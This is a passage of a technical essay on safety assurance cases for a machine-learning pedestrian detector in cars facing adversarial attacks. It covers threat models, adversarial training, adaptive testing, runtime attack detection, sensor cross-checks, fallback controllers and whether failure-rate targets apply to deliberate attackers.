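| 5. Verification | Test it independently on data the developers have not seen | 208,884 further images |
| 6. Deployment | Test it inside the whole system | 38 driving scenarios, repeated with small random changes |

AMLAS takes the requirements for the whole vehicle as given. SACE, a companion method from York, covers the system in its surroundings (Lloyd's Register Foundation, *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*). *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) reports uses of AMLAS in healthcare, road vehicles and aerospace.

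ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to AI in production cars. It extends two older standards, ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for systems that work as designed but misjudge a situation. It helps manufacturers write a safety argument for each project, but gives no detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk because uses differ too much and the technology changes too fast. It also covers the years after the sale, including field data, retraining and regular reviews of the argument. ISO already lists the document for revision.

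UL 4600 is a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It gives criteria for judging a safety case but doesn't prescribe the case's form (*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*). The example car has a human driver, and UL (2023) excludes the question of how well driver assistance reduces risk when a driver is in control. The standard's treatment of exclusions is still useful for the threat model.

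ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 do not fully cover attacks. Borg and colleagues note that ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks, so they gave security a low priority in SMIRK. The stated scope of ISO/PAS 8800 lists inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults, but not attacks. UL 4600 includes physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor, but otherwise requires little more than a security plan. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) lists cybersecurity among the reasons safety cases for autonomous vehicles are hard to write.

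The manufacturer of the example system therefore has to add claims about attackers. Five would cover the main needs:

1. The threat model is complete enough.
2. The detector resists attacks within the threat model.
3. Results meet their deadline under attack.
4. The system notices failures and changes to a safe fallback.
5. The manufacturer learns of weaknesses in service and repairs them.

### Claim 1: the threat model is complete enough

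The harmful results of attacks are much easier to list than the attacks themselves, which nobody can list in full. At a workshop, Borg and colleagues identified two such results: a missed pedestrian and "ghost braking", which means braking when no pedestrian is there. An attacker could also make the system brake too late or switch itself off. Engineers can work backwards from each result through the brakes, controller, tracker, detector and camera, and ask who could cause it at each point.

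The supporting evidence would be a record of this analysis, a review by people outside the project and a reason for every exclusion. For the example system, the record might begin like this:

| Attacker | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who wears or places a printed pattern | Included | Needs no access to the car |
| Someone with a projector and the weights from another car of the same model | Included | One stolen unit can expose the whole fleet |
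| Someone who replaces the software in the car | Covered by signed boot and attestation | The network cannot protect itself |
| Someone who pushes a realistic dummy into the road | Excluded | Braking is the right response |
| Someone who cuts a brake line | Excluded | Mechanical safeguards have to deal with this |

UL 4600 makes exclusions harder to abuse. A manufacturer may exclude snow from a vehicle's operating conditions, but must still argue that an unexpected snowfall would not create an unacceptable risk. Exclusions of attackers should be handled the same way. If the case excludes anyone who has the network's weights, it should also cover what happens once somebody extracts them.

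Current methods produce a careful list of known attacks but leave doubt about unknown ones. In September 2026, researchers published striped patterns that changed the distances measured by stereo cameras. A threat model completed that August could not have included them. The manufacturer should therefore date the threat model and name somebody to update it.

### Claim 2: the detector resists attacks

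The best-established way to make a network more resistant is adversarial training. Engineers attack the network while they train it and teach it the right answer for each altered picture. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The maximum is the gradient attack, and the minimum is ordinary training, applied to the attacked pictures.

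If every attack takes seven steps, training needs about eight times as much computation as usual. This computation happens in the manufacturer's data centre, so the finished network runs no slower in the car. The loss of accuracy is more serious, especially for small networks. On a standard set of small photographs, adversarial training cut the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' narrower network on ordinary pictures from 92.7% to 79.4%. The accuracy of a network with layers ten times as wide fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. After this training, the two networks reached only 43.7% and 45.8% against a strong attack that could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. Their smallest networks for handwritten digits learned nothing useful under adversarial training.

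Lower accuracy on ordinary pictures can cost lives too. Suppose adversarial training raises the share of ordinary pedestrians that the system misses from 2% to 4%, but lowers the share it misses under attack from 90% to 40%. If a fraction $q$ of all encounters involves an attack, the training reduces the total number of misses only when

$$0.50\,q > 0.02\,(1-q)$$

which means that $q$ must exceed 3.8%, or about one encounter in 26. Real attacks are surely much rarer. A manufacturer could still justify adversarial training if a larger network avoided most of the loss, but it would have to show this on the production model.

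Training the detector against small changes to every pixel gives little reason to expect it to resist a printed patch, so engineers also have to train it on patches at realistic sizes and angles.

#### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack to defeat it. This matters because a defence can stop an existing attack without making the network much harder to fool. For example, *Robust Machine Learning Systems* (Shafique, Naseer and colleagues, 2020) points out that most attacks ignore the filters that smooth an image before it reaches the network, and that these filters weaken such attacks. An attacker who knows about the filter can treat it and the network as a single system and look for a pattern that still fools the network after filtering.

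Many defences have failed adaptive tests. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine newly published defences. Seven worked mainly by making the gradient hard to follow, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes attacks that defeated 13 more defences, even though the designers had tried to test against informed attackers. The drone check PercepGuard also failed an adaptive test when researchers redesigned their umbrella.

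Good evidence for this claim would come from an independent team with the network's weights, a full description of the defences and several months to work. The team would print its best patterns and test them on a closed track with a moving dummy. It would report whether the car braked in time as well as the success rate per frame.

Current methods can provide such measurements, and formal proofs can add guarantees for small changes to particular images. Hawkins and colleagues doubt that users learn much from these guarantees. They write that knowing a network withstands pixel changes of up to 0.06 for one image does little to show how it will perform in rain.

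Even if the team tries 300 patterns and none works, considerable doubt remains. If it had chosen them at random from all printable patterns of a certain kind, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of that kind work. Even a fraction that small could be enough for an attacker, who doesn't choose at random and needs only one pattern that works.

### Claim 3: results meet their deadline

In the example of a pedestrian who appears 30 metres ahead, the car has 1.17 seconds before it must be braking hard. Suppose the manufacturer allows perception 0.3 seconds of this. The best evidence would combine three things:

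- a work budget for every stage whose running time depends on the picture
- measurements on the production computer with every budget full, all other programs running and the chip at its highest permitted temperature, since many chips slow down when hot
- a separate hardware timer that starts the fallback if no result arrives within 0.3 seconds

The timer is the strongest of these because it works whatever caused the delay. But it only turns a late result into a missing one, so the claim depends on the quality of the fallback.

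Published cases fall well short of this. Borg and colleagues required SMIRK to process at least 10 images per second and confirmed that it did so during ordinary simulated drives, but they did not try to overload it. AMLAS requires an argument that the test computer is similar enough to the one in the product, but Hawkins and colleagues leave that argument for others to develop.

Even thorough measurements may miss the longest possible delay, because programs that share memory can delay each other in combinations that the testers never tried. The test also needs a dummy pedestrian that the tracker must keep following, because the system can exclude real people when its work budget is full.

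### Claim 4: failures lead to a safe fallback

A runtime detector checks for signs of an attack while the system is working. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) monitors a chip's power use, because adversarial examples produce unusual activity in a network, which slightly changes how much power the chip draws. Before deployment, Paul and Zuzak record the power use for about 100 ordinary inputs of each class. They choose one recording per class as a template and calculate how closely the others match it. In use, AdvScan compares each new recording with the template for the predicted class. It raises an alarm if the match is so poor that it would occur less than once in 100,000 ordinary inputs.

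In 318,400 tests on two microcontrollers, AdvScan missed 40 adversarial examples and raised no false alarms. Checking an input on the chip raised the total time from about 1 millisecond to 2.6. The tests used small networks that classify digits, small photographs or spoken words. A pedestrian detector outputs many boxes instead of one class, so engineers would first have to decide what to use as a template.

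False alarms could also become a problem at the camera's frame rate. The example camera delivers 108,000 frames an hour, so a threshold of one in 100,000 would cause about one false alarm an hour if the statistics are accurate. The tests don't rule this out, because their published percentages imply roughly 70,000 ordinary inputs, too few to expect even one false alarm at that rate. Temperature and ageing also change a chip's power use, and Paul and Zuzak recommend repeating the calibration from time to time.

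AdvScan was also tested against attackers who knew about it. These attackers reduced their changes to the input until the alarm stopped, but in all 500 runs the resulting input no longer fooled the network. A stronger attacker would search for an input that both fools the network and keeps power use normal. Until somebody tests this, the 40 misses describe AdvScan's performance only against attacks that were not designed to evade it.

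How a system responds to an anomaly alarm matters as much as the alarm itself. SMIRK includes an anomaly detector that rejects pictures unlike its training data. This detector reduced false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but raised missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. SMIRK does not brake when the anomaly detector rejects a picture, so an attacker could hide a pedestrian by making the picture look unusual, without fooling the pedestrian detector. A system that may be attacked should treat the contents of a rejected picture as unknown rather than assume that no pedestrian is present.

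#### Checks between sensors

A camera and a radar measure different things, so a pattern that fools one often has no effect on the other. How much this helps depends on the rule that combines them. The table assumes that an attacker can fool the camera in 60% of attempts and the radar in 5%, independently, whether the aim is to hide a pedestrian or to fake one:

| Rule for braking | Attacker hides a pedestrian | Attacker causes false braking |
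|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | 3% | 62% |
| Both sensors must agree | 62% | 3% |

SMIRK and the example system require their sensors to agree before braking, which protects well against ghost braking. But an attacker can then hide a pedestrian by fooling only one sensor. A manufacturer can compromise, for example by having the system issue a warning or brake lightly when only one sensor detects something.

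The advantage disappears if one object fools both sensors. UL describes attacks that make a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detect objects that aren't there or miss real ones. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues designed 3D-printed objects whose shape misled a camera and a lidar together. The attack succeeded in more than 90% of cases against the software that combines sensor data in open-source driving systems. If one object fooled both sensors in the same 60% of attempts, all four figures in the table would be 60%.

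A second network is an even less independent check. *3D Guard-Layer* (Kurshan, Xie and Franzon, 2025) proposes a safety layer stacked on the main chip, with backup models that can take over during an attack, which would avoid the delay of contacting a server. However, because adversarial examples often transfer between models, the manufacturer would have to show that the backup withstands attacks on the main model.

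#### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers can also limit how much the system depends on the network. In the Simplex architecture, a design from control engineering, a complex controller runs the system while a small monitor checks whether a simple controller could still prevent harm if it took over immediately. The monitor switches to the simple controller before it is too late for that controller to prevent harm.

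In the example car, the simple controller could use only the radar and brake for any object on a collision course at a distance

$$d \le \frac{v^2}{2a} + v\,t_s + m$$

where $v$ is the speed, $a$ the braking rate, $t_s$ the time needed to switch and brake, and $m$ a margin. At 50 km/h, with 7 m/s², 0.3 seconds and 2 metres, the controller would brake at 20 metres. This program has few inputs and no trained weights, so engineers can prove that it follows the rule. The proof assumes that the radar's distance is correct.

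The rule is simple because it leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is recognizing pedestrians. A person reflects radar weakly and a metal drain cover strongly, so the controller might miss a child beside a parked van and brake for the drain cover. Manufacturers add cameras to solve this problem. The verified controller is a useful last resort, but it can't replace the detector.

A gentler fallback would warn the driver and slow the car. At 30 km/h, the driver and the system would have 3 seconds instead of 1.17 before they had to brake hard for the same pedestrian, which is enough time for most attentive drivers.

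#### Attacks on the fallback

An attacker who can trigger a fallback at will has some control over the car. Suppose another car follows the example car at 50 km/h with a gap of one second, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the example car brakes at 7 m/s² without reason, the car behind hits it at about 35 km/h, even if its driver then brakes just as hard. Borg and colleagues judged that drivers cannot counteract ghost braking, whereas a driver who sees a pedestrian can brake when the system fails to.

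Braking at 3 m/s² would give the driver behind enough time to stop. But a car braking this gently would still be moving at 13 km/h when it reached a real pedestrian 30 metres ahead, even if it started braking at once. The car could brake gently on weak evidence of danger and hard on strong evidence, but an attacker would then try to fake strong evidence.

A limit on the number of fallbacks per trip would create a different vulnerability, because the attacker could use up the limit with harmless false alarms and then hide a real pedestrian from the detector. Frequent false alarms might also persuade the driver to switch the system off.

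The evidence for this claim should therefore include tests that attack the fallback itself, with other vehicles behind the car. Testers can measure how often an attacker triggers it and what happens each time. Current methods can show that a fallback starts when needed, but showing that an attacker can't trigger it at other times is much harder.

### Claim 5: weaknesses are reported and repaired

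Even a good assurance case will miss some attacks, so the manufacturer needs a way to learn about them. Under AMLAS, engineers log erroneous behaviour when they integrate the network into the system. ISO/PAS 8800 continues this after the sale, when the manufacturer collects field data, assesses the risk and, if necessary, retrains the network and obtains new approval. UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators, which measure whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold.

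A useful indicator for the example system would be how often the driver brakes hard for an object that the radar detected but the camera missed. One such event may mean nothing, but 20 in a week at the same crossing would justify a visit. The car would have to store a few seconds of video, which raises privacy questions. It would also need enough storage. The stolen Flock camera had recorded thousands of errors because its storage was full.

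The manufacturer could test the whole process with a drill, secretly using a known pattern against a few of its own cars on a test track and measuring how long the engineers took to notice, find the cause and deliver a verified repair. The measured times would be better evidence than a written procedure. Outside researchers have found most of the attacks published so far, so they also need a contact who answers them.

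Repairs take time because engineers have to repeat the verification and deployment tests on the retrained network and check that it hasn't become worse at detecting ordinary pedestrians. If this takes three months and the update needs two more to reach most cars, the weakness can still be exploited for five months. Switching off emergency braking in the meantime would also remove protection against ordinary accidents, so it would make sense only if the attack were common and dangerous. A lower work budget or a stricter sensor check may be a better temporary measure.

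The remaining doubt concerns attacks that leave no trace. If a pattern hides a pedestrian from the detector and the driver brakes gently in time, neither the driver nor the manufacturer has any reason to suspect an attack.

### Failure rates against a deliberate attacker

Safety engineers often set a maximum failure rate. For the most critical functions in a car, the ISO 26262 target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. Engineers disagree about whether the same approach can work for attacks.

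Its supporters can point out that every safety decision needs some estimate of risk. No manufacturer can remove every weakness from a neural network, and money spent on a rare attack isn't available for a common accident. Banks and insurers also estimate the risk of crime, although criminals choose their targets. Without such an estimate, a manufacturer might accept adversarial training that prevents one attack and causes ten ordinary collisions.

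Opponents reply that a hardware fault occurs regardless of its consequences, whereas an attacker looks for the worst case. Suppose the detector fails on one frame in a billion. One car would meet such a frame by chance about once in 9,300 hours of driving, but an attacker who finds the right pattern can show it to every car that passes. A successful attack can also become common quickly once somebody publishes it. The US FDA prefers to judge how easy a weakness is to exploit, which fits this view.

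Multiplying the miss rates of separate sensors causes a similar problem. If a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and the misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. That calculation doesn't apply to an object designed to fool both sensors, because the misses are no longer independent.

Feng and colleagues describe the traditional division, in which safety deals with random faults and security with deliberate attacks. They argue that the two now overlap, because an attacker's laser pulse and a chance reflection can cause the same error in a lidar. This is a good reason to use the same fallback for faults and attacks, but it doesn't imply that both occur at a stable rate.

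Probabilities are useful for conditions that vary by chance, such as the weather, the traffic and the car's exact path, but the opponents are right that they don't suit what the attacker chooses, such as the pattern. A tester can look for the most effective pattern and report how often it works, for example in 12 of 100 approaches. The number of attempts per year remains a guess, so the manufacturer should calculate the risk for a wide range of values and see whether the decision changes.

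A defence against attack is often not worth adding. In the earlier example, adversarial training was worthwhile only if more than one encounter in 26 involved an attack, which is far above any plausible rate. A work budget that never affects ordinary traffic has almost no drawback, so it is worth having even if nobody ever attacks the car. Decisions that fall between these two, such as how readily the car should brake when its sensors disagree, are harder.
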